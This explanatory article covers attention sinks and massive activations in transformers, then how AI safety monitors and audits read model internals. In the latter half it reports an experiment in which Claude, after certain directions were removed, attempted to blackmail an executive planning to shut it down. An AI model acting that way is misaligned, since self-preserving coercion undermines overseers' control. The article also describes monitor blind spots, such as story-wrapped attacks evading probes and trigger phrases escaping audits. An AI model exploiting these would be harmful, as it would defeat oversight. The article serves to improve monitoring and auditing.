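Ablation can't show whether a network's design makes supporting work necessary, because a trained network has already adapted to its design, as GPT-2 had to LayerNorm. Researchers have therefore changed the design and retrained, looking at attention sinks and massive activations. The supporting work has sometimes disappeared, sometimes moved to another part of the network and sometimes stayed where it was.

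### A key that belongs to no token

Attention heads use the first token as a place to put attention they don't need. The most direct alternative is to give each head a place of its own. Sun, Chen and colleagues added a learned key k′ and a learned value v′ to every head of a small GPT-2. These belong to no token and are the same for every text. If s′ is the score of the current query against k′, the head's output becomes

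(exp(s′) v′ + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) vⱼ) / (exp(s′) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ))

A head with a high s′ and a v′ close to zero adds almost nothing, and no token in the text needs a special key or value for this to work.

For comparison, they also trained a standard GPT-2 and one with a learned sink token at the start of every sequence. All three models performed equally well. The standard model and the one with the sink token developed massive activations, but the model with the extra keys and values did not. The sink token probably didn't help because it passes through the layers like any other token, so the model still has to turn its vector into a suitable key and value for each head.

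Gu and colleagues tested which half of the addition matters, using their small models with about 60 million parameters.

| Addition | Heads with a sink on the first token | Heads with a sink on the addition | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | – | 3.73 |
| Learned sink token | 0% | 74.1% | 3.72 |
| Learned key and value in each head | 0.04% | 72.8% | 3.72 |
| Learned key in each head, value fixed at zero | 0% | 73.3% | 3.72 |
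| Learned value added to each head's output | 17.5% | – | 3.73 |

The attention sinks moved to the addition whenever it included a key. Adding only a value made almost no difference, because a constant added to a head's output can't receive attention.

The share of heads with a sink also quadrupled when one was available from the start, although the loss hardly changed. In the standard design, training has to make a sink out of an ordinary token, and in these small models it did so for 18% of heads. That figure therefore understated how many heads could use a default.

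Gu and colleagues then fixed the extra value at several nonzero lengths. In one series, 70% of heads had a sink on the extra key at a length of 1, 44% at a length of 5, and 1.5% at a length of 20, where sinks on the first token came back in 26% of heads. Massive activations also came back. The loss stayed between 3.71 and 3.72 throughout. A sink that adds a large fixed vector is evidently a poor place for unneeded attention, so the model forms another on the first token. This supports the no-op account of sinks, at least in small language models.

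### Weights that need not add up to one

Another approach is to drop the rule that attention weights must sum to one. Sigmoid attention computes each weight separately, as 1 / (1 + exp(−s)) for a score s. If 100 tokens all have a score of −10, softmax gives each of them 1% of the attention, and the head outputs the average of their values. With sigmoid attention, the 100 weights sum to about 0.0045, so the head's output is close to zero.

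In the small models, sigmoid attention reduced the share of heads with a sink from 18.2% to 0.4%, and the loss fell from 3.73 to 3.70. When Gu and colleagues divided the sigmoid weights by their sum, so that the weights added up to one, 30.2% of heads had a sink. The sinks therefore depend on the normalization and not on the exponential function in softmax.

The result also held in models with 1 billion parameters, where sigmoid attention reduced the share from 45.1% to 2.5%. To compute their sink score, Gu and colleagues divided each sigmoid weight by the sum of the weights, so the score measures how a head distributes its attention, not how much it attends overall. The sigmoid models had no massive activations at either size.

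The larger sigmoid model had a loss of 3.10, compared with 3.07 for the softmax model, so its perplexity was about 3% higher. Sigmoid attention was slightly better in the small models and slightly worse in the large ones, so these experiments don't show whether it would perform worse than softmax in a model of current size.

### A gate on each head's output

Engineers can also keep softmax and add an off switch after it. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared more than 30 variants of this idea. In the best one, a gate multiplies every entry of a head's averaged value vector by a number between 0 and 1:

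Y′ = Y × sigmoid(XW)

Here Y is the head's averaged value vector, X is the current token's vector after normalization, and W is a learned matrix. The gate multiplies Y entry by entry, and the result goes through the output matrix as usual. If an entry of XW is −5, the gate lets through only 0.7% of the corresponding entry of Y, whatever the head attended to.

The researchers tested the variants in mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters, each trained on 400 billion tokens. The next table shows the average share of attention that the first token received, and the largest activation in each layer, averaged over layers.

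| Gate | Attention to first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
| One per entry of each head's output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
| One per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.79 |
| One per entry, shared by all heads in a layer | 30.1% | 286 | 5.80 |
| On the value vectors, before averaging | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 |
| Learned constants that ignore the input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.92 |
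| One per entry, never below one half | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 |

The weaker variants show that the sink let each head switch off separately, on some tokens and not others. A shared gate can't switch off one head while other heads stay active. Learned constants can reduce a head's output, but only by the same amount on every token. A gate that never goes below one half can't switch a head off at all, and it left the sink almost as strong as before.

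A gate on the value vectors depends on the token a head attends to, not on the token collecting information. It can shrink the first token's value, which may be why the massive activations nearly disappeared. But to add nothing to a particular token, a head still has to attend to something with a small value, and much of the attention sink therefore remained.

Even with the best gate, some preference for the first token remains. If a head spread its attention evenly across the 4,096-token training sequences, the first token would get only about 0.2% on average.

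A gate with one value per head, which acts as an off switch, removes most of the sink and adds only 1.6 million parameters, about 0.01% of the model. The extra parameters don't explain the lower perplexity, because adding 400 million parameters as four more experts lowered it only to 5.96.

The sink's disappearance doesn't explain all of the improvement. The model whose gate never goes below one half kept the sink but still achieved about half of the best gate's reduction in perplexity. Qiu and colleagues attribute this gain to the gate's nonlinearity. Without a gate, the value and output matrices act as a single linear map, and adding a nonlinear step between them lets the head compute more kinds of function. A gated model can therefore differ from an ordinary one in what its heads compute, as well as in whether it has sinks.

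Sun, Canziani and colleagues repeated the test with 7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. One gate per entry cut the share of heads with a sink from 46.0% to 4.5%, and one gate per head cut it to 6.4%. A single gate for all heads in a layer cut it only to 31.2%, and with gates that did not depend on the input it stayed above 41%. Perplexity was between 10.0 and 10.2 in all these models.

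They also tried a gate that depended only on which word or word fragment the current token was, and 31.1% of heads still had a sink. Such a gate would be enough in the Bigram-Backcopy toy task, where the current character alone determines whether the head is useful, but in real text that evidently depends mostly on the context.

### What the gate changes besides the sink

Gated models were also easier to train. When Qiu and colleagues trained 48-layer models with 1.7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens at a high learning rate, the gated model trained normally but the ungated one failed. They suggest that massive activations make training less stable by amplifying rounding errors in 16-bit arithmetic. An extra normalization step after each block also prevented training from failing in a similar model, which fits this explanation.

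The gate helped most when Qiu and colleagues extended models to texts longer than any in their training data. They trained a gated and an ungated model on texts of up to 32,000 tokens. On 32,000-token texts, the two scored almost the same (79.8 and 79.5) on RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts. The researchers then rescaled the position encoding, without further training, so that the models could read 128,000 tokens. At that length, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated model 31.7. Even on texts of 32,000 tokens, the ungated model's score fell to 37.9 after the rescaling, while the gated model's fell only to 72.9.

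Qiu and colleagues suspect that the ungated model's sinks depend on the original position encoding and fail when that encoding changes. They did not test this directly, as they could have by restoring the sinks' attention after the rescaling. If they are right, the sinks did no harm within the range the model was trained for but made its attention heads' default behavior fragile beyond it.

### Removing sinks and massive activations separately

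First-token sinks and massive activations may not be parts of a single mechanism, even though extra keys, sigmoid attention and the best gates remove both. Sun, Canziani and colleagues had already separated the two with an extra normalization step. The next table shows more extreme cases, all in 7-billion-parameter models.

| Change | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
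| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Normalize each block's output, and only queries and keys on the way in | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Replace normalization with DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Train only on predictions after at least 1,024 tokens | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

DynamicTanh squashes each entry of a vector separately into a limited range. Because it doesn't divide the whole vector by its size, a massive activation can no longer give every first token nearly the same key and value. The massive activations disappeared, but sinks became more common. The first token still served as the default, so the model must have learned another way to give it a stable key.

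In the last row, by contrast, sinks became much rarer while the largest activation grew tenfold. Few heads in this model have a sink, so massive activations probably have a use besides supplying sinks, but the experiment doesn't show what it is.

None of these changes made perplexity worse, which shows that models trained on 100 billion tokens need neither sinks nor massive activations for ordinary next-token prediction, even though zeroing the massive activations destroys the performance of some trained models. Commercial models are trained on far more tokens, however, and perplexity can stay the same while performance on tasks such as multi-step mathematics gets worse.

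### How massive activations grow during training

In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, Kim, Shin and Park (2026) followed both phenomena through training. They trained Pythia-410M with and without Qiu and colleagues' gate and compared checkpoints. In the ungated model, attention to the first token rose sharply in the middle and late layers. By the end of training, the first token's vector had also become much longer than other tokens' vectors in those layers. The gate strongly reduced both effects.

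| At the end of training | Without gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|
| Average attention to the first token | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| Gradient of the first token's value, relative to other tokens | 25.4 | 5.7 |
| Largest activation | 320 | 67 |

The middle row is part of a proposed explanation for massive activations. In training, the gradient of the first token's value vector is a sum over all the tokens that attend to it:

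gradient = Σₜ (attention from t to the first token) × (gate at t) × (gradient of the head's gated output at t)

Suppose 1,000 tokens each give the first token half of their attention. Those weights add up to 500, so the first token's value receives a very large gradient if the tokens' gradients point in similar directions. If every gate lets through 11.6%, the average in Qiu and colleagues' best model, the total falls to 58.

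Kim and colleagues build on a proposal by Chen and Yao (2026) that massive activations are a response to this pressure. Normalization divides a vector by its size, so a given change to a long vector moves the normalized version less than the same change to a short one. Doubling the vector's length roughly halves the gradient that passes back through the normalization layer. A massive activation could therefore weaken the gradients that the first token receives from the many tokens attending to it.

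Kim and colleagues tested one step of this account directly. In a gated model with about a billion parameters, they held the attention weights and the incoming gradients fixed and recalculated the first token's gradient without the gate. The gradient was much larger in every layer. This confirms that the gate weakens the gradient, but not that the gradient causes massive activations, because the gate changes many other things during training.

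The models trained only on long-context predictions are hard to reconcile with a simple version of the account. They had few sinks, which should have meant less pressure on the first token, yet their activations were larger than ever. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also found that increasing the training text from 100 billion to 200 billion tokens raised the share of heads with a sink from 46% to 63% but reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 1,848. Massive activations therefore don't simply grow with sinks. Extra gradient on the first token may help start them without determining their size.

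### In vision models, the work moves

Gating had a different effect in vision transformers. Fesser and colleagues trained versions of a large vision transformer for 50 epochs and counted the sinks per image. The gate reduced no-op sinks from 0.25 to zero, as expected, but raised broadcast sinks, which send the same substantial vector to many tokens, from 0.09 to 3.80.

An added global pathway gives the model another route for shared information. It takes a weighted average of all tokens' vectors and returns it to every token through a gate. The average has no position in the sequence, so no head can attend to it and it can't become a sink.

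On the toy broadcast task, the model didn't use the added pathway, and one token still received up to 91% of the attention. Fesser and colleagues therefore added a training penalty on the part of attention's output that is the same for every token. This lowered the figure to 6% and barely changed the error, which went from 0.140 to 0.144. In language models, by contrast, the extra key attracted sinks without any penalty.

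In the full-sized vision model, the same pathway and penalty reduced broadcast sinks, but the best-performing model kept some of them.

| Vision model | Broadcast sinks per image | ImageNet accuracy | Score for outlining objects (Pascal VOC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.09 | 60.2% | 0.601 |
| Gate | 3.80 | 61.0% | 0.595 |
| Global pathway with penalty | 0.04 | 54.9% | 0.527 |
| Gate and global pathway with penalty | 0.53 | 60.6% | 0.610 |

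The model with the fewest broadcast sinks performed worst. The penalty either discouraged shared updates that the model needed or interfered with other useful work. The number of sinks is therefore a poor measure of wasted capacity in these models.

Some of the new broadcast sinks may also broadcast less than they seem to. In a gated model, a head can attend to a token with a large value and still add nothing, because the gate can suppress the head's output. Such a head would look like a broadcaster if judged only by its attention and values, even when it was dormant. Checking the gate values at each sink would show how many of the 3.80 are of this kind.

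A simpler way to move this work is to add registers, which are extra learned tokens that contain no part of the image. Darcet and colleagues introduced them in 2023 to stop vision transformers from using image patches as sinks. In a version of DINOv2-G with registers, Fesser and colleagues found that the registers took over most of the sinks' attention. Most of these register sinks had small values and acted as no-ops, while a smaller group broadcast information to other tokens. The network still did the same kind of work, but mostly in the registers instead of the image patches.

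Darcet and colleagues suggested that registers collect information about the whole image. Sun, Chen and colleagues tested this by replacing every register's vector, after every layer, with its average over 10,000 images. ImageNet accuracy stayed at 87.0% in the largest model and changed by at most 0.2 points in three smaller ones. For ImageNet classification, then, the registers supply constants, much like the extra keys and values in GPT-2. Other tasks might use whatever image information the registers hold.

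### From experiments to deployed models

Some deployed models now give attention an explicit way to do nothing. Kim and colleagues report that Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses the gate that Qiu and colleagues developed at the same company. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) describes a larger change in Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and a context window of 1 million tokens.

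Kimi K3 uses softmax attention in only 24 of its 93 layers, and those layers have a gate. Its immediate predecessor used softmax attention in every layer. K3's other 69 layers use a form of linear attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of comparing each token with all earlier ones. These layers don't produce attention weights that add up to one, so the usual sink score doesn't apply to them. K3 also replaces the plain running sum of the residual stream with a weighted selection of earlier layers' outputs.

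It is unknown whether the gate still prevents sinks at a million tokens. Qiu and colleagues' published results stop at 128,000 tokens, and Rizwan and colleagues say the Kimi K3 report gives benchmark scores but no measurements of sinks. They propose tests for the released model, but so far have run them only on four models of their own, with about 1 million parameters each and texts of at most 768 tokens.

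In these tiny models, attention to the first token averaged 26.1% with the gate and 31.6% without it. That difference is smaller than the variation between training runs, as three runs of the ungated model gave 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5%. After only 1,500 training steps, the gates were still mostly open, letting through an average of 68.6% of the signal, compared with 11.6% in Qiu and colleagues' model. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about gated models at full scale, but it shows that adding a gate doesn't guarantee that the model will learn to use it.

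Another comparison kept the design the same and changed the training objective. When the ungated model had to predict every token, the first token received 31.6% of the attention. When it only had to answer a question at the end of each sequence, the share was 4.9%. Spreading attention evenly over these 96-token sequences would give the first token about 4.4%, because early tokens have few others to attend to, so the second model had practically no sink. Both versions answered about a third of the questions correctly, not much better than the 25% they could have scored by guessing among the possible answers in the text. The result needs repeating in models that can do the task, but it fits the idea that sinks form because a head has to produce an output even where none is useful.

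### How far a percentage carries over

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models of different designs on the same amount of text, and designs with almost equal perplexity had very different shares of sink heads.

| Design | Heads with a sink | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Gate on each entry of the heads' outputs | 4.5% | 10.0 |
| Standard Llama-style design | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Half as many heads, each twice as large | 52.1% | 10.1 |
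| DynamicTanh instead of normalization | 61.0% | 10.0 |
| Plain neurons instead of gated ones | 69.3% | 10.1 |

Some of these changes have no obvious connection with sinks. Replacing gated neurons with plain ones raised the share by half, even though it doesn't change the design of the attention heads. A figure such as the 99% for LLaMA3-8B therefore describes one design and one training recipe, and can't be used as an estimate for Qwen3-Next, Kimi K3, or transformers in general.

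The need to keep heads quiet seems to remain even when the sinks mostly disappear. In Qiu and colleagues' best model, which had almost no sink, the gates blocked an average of 88% of the heads' output. Someone who counted the heads with at least 30% of their attention on the first token would find few in such a model, and might wrongly conclude that nearly all the heads were processing the text.

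## Where monitors and audits should look

A monitor runs while people use a language model and raises an alarm when, for example, someone asks for help with a cyberattack. It needs a place in the network where it can reliably detect the property it is watching for. An audit examines the model, often before release, to establish which parts cause a behaviour and whether the model might behave differently in other situations. A trained network has many places where such a property can be detected, and many of them do little to cause the behaviour being audited.

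### Reading a property and finding its cause

The usual tool for reading a model's internal activations is a probe, a small classifier trained on them. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained probes to distinguish harmful instructions from harmless ones, one for each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model. More than half were over 95% accurate.

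Probe accuracy does not identify which heads cause the model's refusals. Over 500 heads had accurate probes, and the researchers removed between 10 and 300 of the best at a time. For the same loss of general ability, this consistently changed refusals less than removing weights chosen for their effect on refusals.

The residual stream helps explain why probes succeed on so many heads. Once an early layer has written into it that a request is harmful, every later layer can read this information until something overwrites it. If layer 5 of this 32-layer model wrote it, all 864 heads in the 27 later layers would have access to it, or 84% of the model's heads. Probes could succeed on most of them even if only a handful used the information.

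Probes can also miss parts of a network that affect its behavior. A probe detects differences between two groups of activations, so it finds nothing in a part that outputs the same thing for both. For example, zeroing the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B ruins the model, but a probe for harmful requests would learn almost nothing from them because they are nearly constant. The same is true of any infrastructure that supplies a fixed default.

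The model's refusals depended on a few per cent of its weights when measured by the effect of removing weights rather than by probes. That figure excludes weights that also matter for general ability. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights that mattered most for refusals without making this exclusion, the model also became much worse at ordinary tasks, so refusing evidently depends on some of the same weights as general ability. Holding the identified weights fixed during further training didn't reliably stop that training from weakening the refusals, so an auditor who finds these weights unchanged can't conclude that the behaviour is unchanged.

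Two training methods from 2026 try to spread safety behaviour more widely. In one of them, described in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) repeatedly look for a direction in the residual stream that refusals depend on. They block it along with every direction found earlier and train the model to refuse without them. In five models, this cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, by 90–97%. The models still complied with 88.5% of harmless test requests on average.

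Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, apply the same idea to neurons. During fine-tuning, they gradually switch off the neurons that refusals rely on most, so that other neurons have to take over. They tested four models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. Afterwards, even removing three times as many neurons as in the original models had little effect on refusals. The method isn't designed to protect against someone deliberately fine-tuning the model again.

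Spreading a behaviour across several parts of a network makes it sturdier but harder to audit. As with backup heads, auditors would have to remove the parts together to find out what they contribute.

### Which tokens a monitor should read

A monitor has one activation vector per token and must reach one decision from them. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe how they did this for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read every token of the prompt at a single layer in the middle of the model.

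The simplest probe averages its scores across all tokens, which fails on long prompts. If 100 tokens in a 900,000-token prompt describe an attack and score 10, while the rest score −1, the average is −0.999. A harmless prompt would average −1, and no practical threshold could separate the two.

Taking the highest score solves this problem but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. If each token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering a false alarm, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens triggers one about 0.1% of the time, and a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens does so about 59% of the time. Kramár and colleagues' results show both problems.

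| How the probe combines tokens | Harmless long prompts flagged | Attacks in long prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Learned weighted average | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Highest score | 44.0% | 0.0% |
| Highest weighted average over any 10 neighbouring tokens | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Learned weighted average, trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% |

The learned weights come from a softmax, so they probably fail on long prompts because hundreds of thousands of small weights add up, which is also why an attention sink weakens in a long context. Training on long prompts fixed this but took 22 times the resources of training on short ones. The 10-token window performed almost as well with no long prompts in its training data.

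That probe still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as part of a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21% of these attacks when asked directly to classify the prompts. Google's researchers therefore also tried using the probe to settle clear cases and passing uncertain ones to a language model. This combination had a lower overall error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although these error figures are very uncertain.

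Reading every token isn't always best. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's false claim). They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random example of the behaviour above a random counterexample, so guessing scores 0.5.

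They also added the probes' directions back into the residual stream, a technique called steering, and looked for the block of five layers where this had the most effect. The last column below shows the best score on a kind of text that was not in the probes' training data.

| Behaviour | Best layer for reading (of 32) | Best layers for steering | Best probe on unfamiliar text |
|---|---|---|---|
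| Deception | 12 | 11–15 | Average over tokens, 0.722 |
| High-stakes situations | 20 | 6–10 | Average over tokens, 0.774 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 6–10 | Last token, 0.879 |

The two last-token probes scored only about 0.69 on high-stakes situations, because the evidence is spread across the whole conversation. The sycophancy examples all followed a template in which only the end of the reply showed whether the model had agreed with the false claim. Averaging diluted that signal. A last-token probe might do worse on sycophancy in ordinary conversation, where agreement can appear anywhere.

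For two of the three behaviours, the property was easiest to read nine or ten layers after the block where steering had the most influence. A monitor can work well at that later layer, but it is too late in the network for an auditor to look for the cause.

Showing that steering along a direction changes a model's answers about deception is weaker than showing that it makes the model deceive. Bajwa and Poesio measured steering mainly by asking the model whether a transcript showed the behaviour. Adding the deception direction shifted those answers but hardly changed how deceptive the model's own replies were.

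The choice of test text mattered as much as the choice of tokens. The high-stakes probes scored between 0.885 and 0.996 on examples like the training data, but every score fell by 0.20 to 0.28 on real conversations. A layer may look ideal on the training examples partly because of a feature that only those examples share.

A probe on a middle layer also can't detect what happens in later layers. For example, entropy neurons in the last MLP layer adjust the model's confidence, and the probe would miss their effect. That matters little for detecting a cyberattack request, but more for detecting when the model is unsure.

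### What to do with sink tokens

Massive activations are so much larger than other activations that they can distort any tool trained on the residual stream. The clearest example is the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, in the hope that each direction, or feature, corresponds to something people can understand. Researchers commonly grade sparse autoencoders by how much of the activations' variance they reproduce.

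In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) show that a single direction can hold up to 99.9% of this variance. Write w for that direction's share. Autoencoders reproduce the direction almost perfectly, so

share of all variance missed ≈ (1 − w) × share of the remaining variance missed

In Qwen-2.5-7B, w was about 99.89%, which leaves 0.11% for everything else. The autoencoder missed 33% of that remainder, or about 0.04% of the total. Its reported score was therefore 99.96%, although it had lost a third of the variation that carries most of the information about the text.

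The dominant direction also misleads people who use these tools to look for causes. Delisle and Tan trained several autoencoders on each model from different random starts, then ranked the features by how much the model's loss rose when they deleted each one. In the five worst-affected models, 43 to 48 of the top 50 features had no counterpart in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 randomly chosen features.

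The features whose deletion did the most damage were thus the least reproducible. Many different sets of features can add up to the dominant direction, as long as their components in other directions cancel. Deleting one feature breaks the cancellation and damages the model's predictions. Most of the damage therefore reflects how one autoencoder happened to split the direction, and is weak evidence of how the model computes its answer.

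The common remedy is to leave certain tokens out. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, excluded activations from start, end and padding tokens. Bajwa and Poesio dropped the fixed markers that the chat format inserts, which diluted the signal and made up 53% of the tokens in a high-stakes training example.

Leaving out tokens by position works only in some models. Without the first token, the dominant direction's share of the variance fell from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but stayed at 99.7% in Qwen2.5-7B. One likely reason is that Qwen2.5-7B tends to use its second token as a sink.

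Filtering out only the start token has a similar weakness, because the first position can be a sink even when it holds another token. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026), researchers swapped the start token with the sixteenth token of each text. A sink appeared at the start token's new position, but the first position also remained a sink. In Llama 2 7B, the first position's sink score fell only from 0.93 to 0.92. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) points out that models without a start token also develop a sink at the first position.

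Removing the dominant direction is more reliable than removing particular tokens. Delisle and Tan subtracted it from every activation before training the autoencoder and added it back to the output. In affected models, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features then recurred in other runs. The autoencoder's reconstructions also did up to 44% less damage when inserted into the model. The autoencoder still missed a substantial part of the remaining variation.

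How much information a tool misses by ignoring sinks depends on the token. A fixed start token has the same vector in every text, so it carries no information about the text. Ignoring a first token that is an ordinary word may lose a little information, although Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that normalization erases most of the differences between sink tokens. A full stop or line break later in the text is riskier to ignore, because it can collect information from the text before it.

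Some researchers also dispute that sinks are empty. *BOS Summary* (2026), which deals with models that process both images and text, cites an argument that the sink encodes structured, global information that shapes the output. Broadcast sinks would fit that description. Before masking a sink, an auditor could compare the length of its value vector with those of other tokens. Fesser and colleagues treated a sink as a no-op if its value vector was at most 0.2 times the average length, and as a broadcast if it was at least 0.5 times.

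Masking sinks also hides changes to the default. If further training altered the vector that hundreds of heads receive from the start token, a tool that ignores that token might detect the effects elsewhere in the text but could not trace them to that token. This is usually acceptable for a monitor, but an audit would need a separate check that the sinks still behave as before.

### Why "idle on our test data" is weak evidence

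Auditors may be tempted to set aside neurons that never fire in testing but, like the dead neurons in OPT, these may just fire too rarely to show up in the sample. If a neuron fires on a fraction p of independent tokens, the chance of seeing no firing in n tokens is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ exp(−pn)

If a neuron fires independently on each token with probability p, its chance of staying silent for n tokens is about e^(-pn). This chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so silence over n tokens rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/n. A neuron that is silent for 10 million tokens could still fire on 3 in every 10 million, or about 300,000 times in a service that processes a trillion tokens.

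To lower the limit to one firing per trillion tokens, the test would have to cover 3 trillion tokens. The problem is also worse for a whole network than for one neuron. If each of the 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B fired on an average of 3 tokens in 10 million, about 23,000 of them would look dead in the test.

Real tokens aren't independent, which weakens the evidence further. A neuron for an obscure subject may fire many times in one document and never in thousands of others. If the 10 million tokens come from 10,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, the effective sample size is closer to 10,000. A neuron that never fired in that sample could still fire in up to 3 of every 10,000 documents. In a trillion tokens, or a billion such documents, that would be 300,000 documents. At 50 firings per document, the neuron would fire 15 million times.

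Both calculations assume that the test text resembles what users will send. If a model misbehaves only after a particular phrase, and the test never includes that phrase, adding more ordinary text won't reveal the misbehavior. An attacker could choose such a phrase deliberately. A test with only one kind of text can also mislead by accident. One attention head in Llama 2 7B is dormant on Wikipedia and active on code, so a test that used only Wikipedia would miss its activity.

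Some interpretability tools discard rare activity by design. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) describes an autoencoder recipe that deletes some features after training, and one criterion for deletion is activating on fewer than one token in a million. A feature just under that limit would fire about 1,000 times in the billion tokens used for training, and about a million times in a trillion tokens. Removing such features makes the list easier to manage but leaves out some of what the tool found.

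Similar activity before and after fine-tuning is also weak evidence that a model hasn't changed. Fine-tuning barely alters the scores that researchers use to identify inactive heads, even though it is meant to change how the model behaves. A head can add vectors of the same length as before but in a different direction.

### A small set of reportable representations

The strongest case for looking in a small part of the network comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026 by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They argue that Claude has a small set of internal representations that it can report on and use for silent reasoning, in addition to a much larger amount of automatic processing.

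Their method measures how a small change to the residual stream at one layer changes the residual stream at the end of the network, both at the same token and at later ones. They average this effect over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix for each layer:

J = average of ∂(final residual stream) / ∂(residual stream at this layer)

Multiplying an activation by J, normalizing the result and applying the model's final scoring matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. Because J is averaged over many contexts, the scores reflect what the activation tends to do across them, not its effect in one text.

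For instance, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a prompt that asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it shows up in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced its direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Unlike most of the best-probed heads in Llama 2, this representation is both readable and a cause of the answer.

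Typically, about 25 of these word directions are active at a time, and together they account for at most 10% of the variance in the residual stream. They carry this kind of content only between about 38% and 92% of the way through the network. Earlier readings are mostly noise, and later ones mainly show the next token.

The researchers tested what this workspace does by removing its ten strongest directions at every token across a range of layers. Performance on multi-step reasoning fell to nearly zero under the heaviest version of this ablation. Performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage barely dropped. Performance on mathematics problems dropped much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

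The workspace also contained information useful to auditors. In one staged test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails that gave it a chance to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The word directions for "fake" and "fictional" were active early on, and the model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. After the researchers removed these and related directions, it attempted blackmail in 13 runs, or 7%.

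Seeing no attempts in 180 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to 1.7%, by the same rule as for silent neurons. The 7% rate under the intervention is well above that, so the intervention revealed a tendency that more runs of the same test might not have uncovered. But the runs used only six prompts, so they are less informative than 180 independent runs. The model still refused in most of the altered runs, often on ethical grounds.

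### What the workspace study implies for coverage

The 10% is a share of variance in the residual stream. It doesn't directly measure the share of heads, neurons or parameters involved, so an auditor can't conclude from it that 90% of the network can be ignored. According to Anthropic, far more components read from and write to the workspace than read from and write to ordinary directions, in some places about a hundred times as many.

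The share of variance may also be a misleading measure of how much content lies outside the workspace. In Qwen-2.5-7B, one direction accounts for almost all of the variance but carries little information about the text. If Claude has a similar direction and the calculation included it, the workspace would account for a larger share of the variance with that direction excluded.

The processing outside the workspace isn't all infrastructure, either. A model without its workspace can still answer exam questions and write fluent text, and much of the processing behind this is task computation. In one experiment, the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the workspace while the model was reading a Spanish passage. The model answered "French" when asked to name the language, but still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Information about the language was evidently present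 in more than one form, and a monitor of the workspace would have detected only the altered one.

The study also shows that an ablation test can miss important routing if it measures only average next-token prediction. Researchers switched off the 1% of heads in the workspace layers that were best at carrying workspace content from one token to another. This changed the model's top prediction at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. But when researchers inserted a concept into the model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything, switching off these heads reduced the rate at which it named the concept from 54% to 9%.

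Anthropic's researchers don't claim that monitoring the workspace is enough. If training reinforced a harmful behaviour often enough, it might become automatic and bypass the workspace, as continuing the Spanish passage did. The method can also miss a plan whose main concept has no single-token name. A reading such as "fake" is therefore useful evidence, but its absence doesn't show that a model has no hidden aim.

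### Concentrated effort or full coverage

An inspector who knows what to look for and has examples of it can reasonably concentrate on the active parts. The Gemini probes read one layer and cost over 10,000 times less than classifying every prompt with a language model. Reading more layers might improve them somewhat, but their most important errors came from how they combined tokens and from unfamiliar kinds of attack. Because this kind of monitor needs only one good place to read, idle neurons and sink heads matter little to it.

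A person who spent one minute on each of the 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B would need more than four working years to look through them all. Automated descriptions reduce this work, but they rely on examples of text that activate a neuron. Testing provides no such examples for neurons that never fired, so those neurons are the hardest to describe.

Checking the whole network matters more when an audit makes a negative claim, such as that a model has no hidden trigger or will never behave in a certain way, because the claim covers every input, including those that activate parts that looked idle. Audits should also cover infrastructure, since a change to a shared default could affect many tasks at once. Retraining can move refusals to other directions and neurons, so an inspector who reuses last year's list of important parts may be checking the wrong ones.

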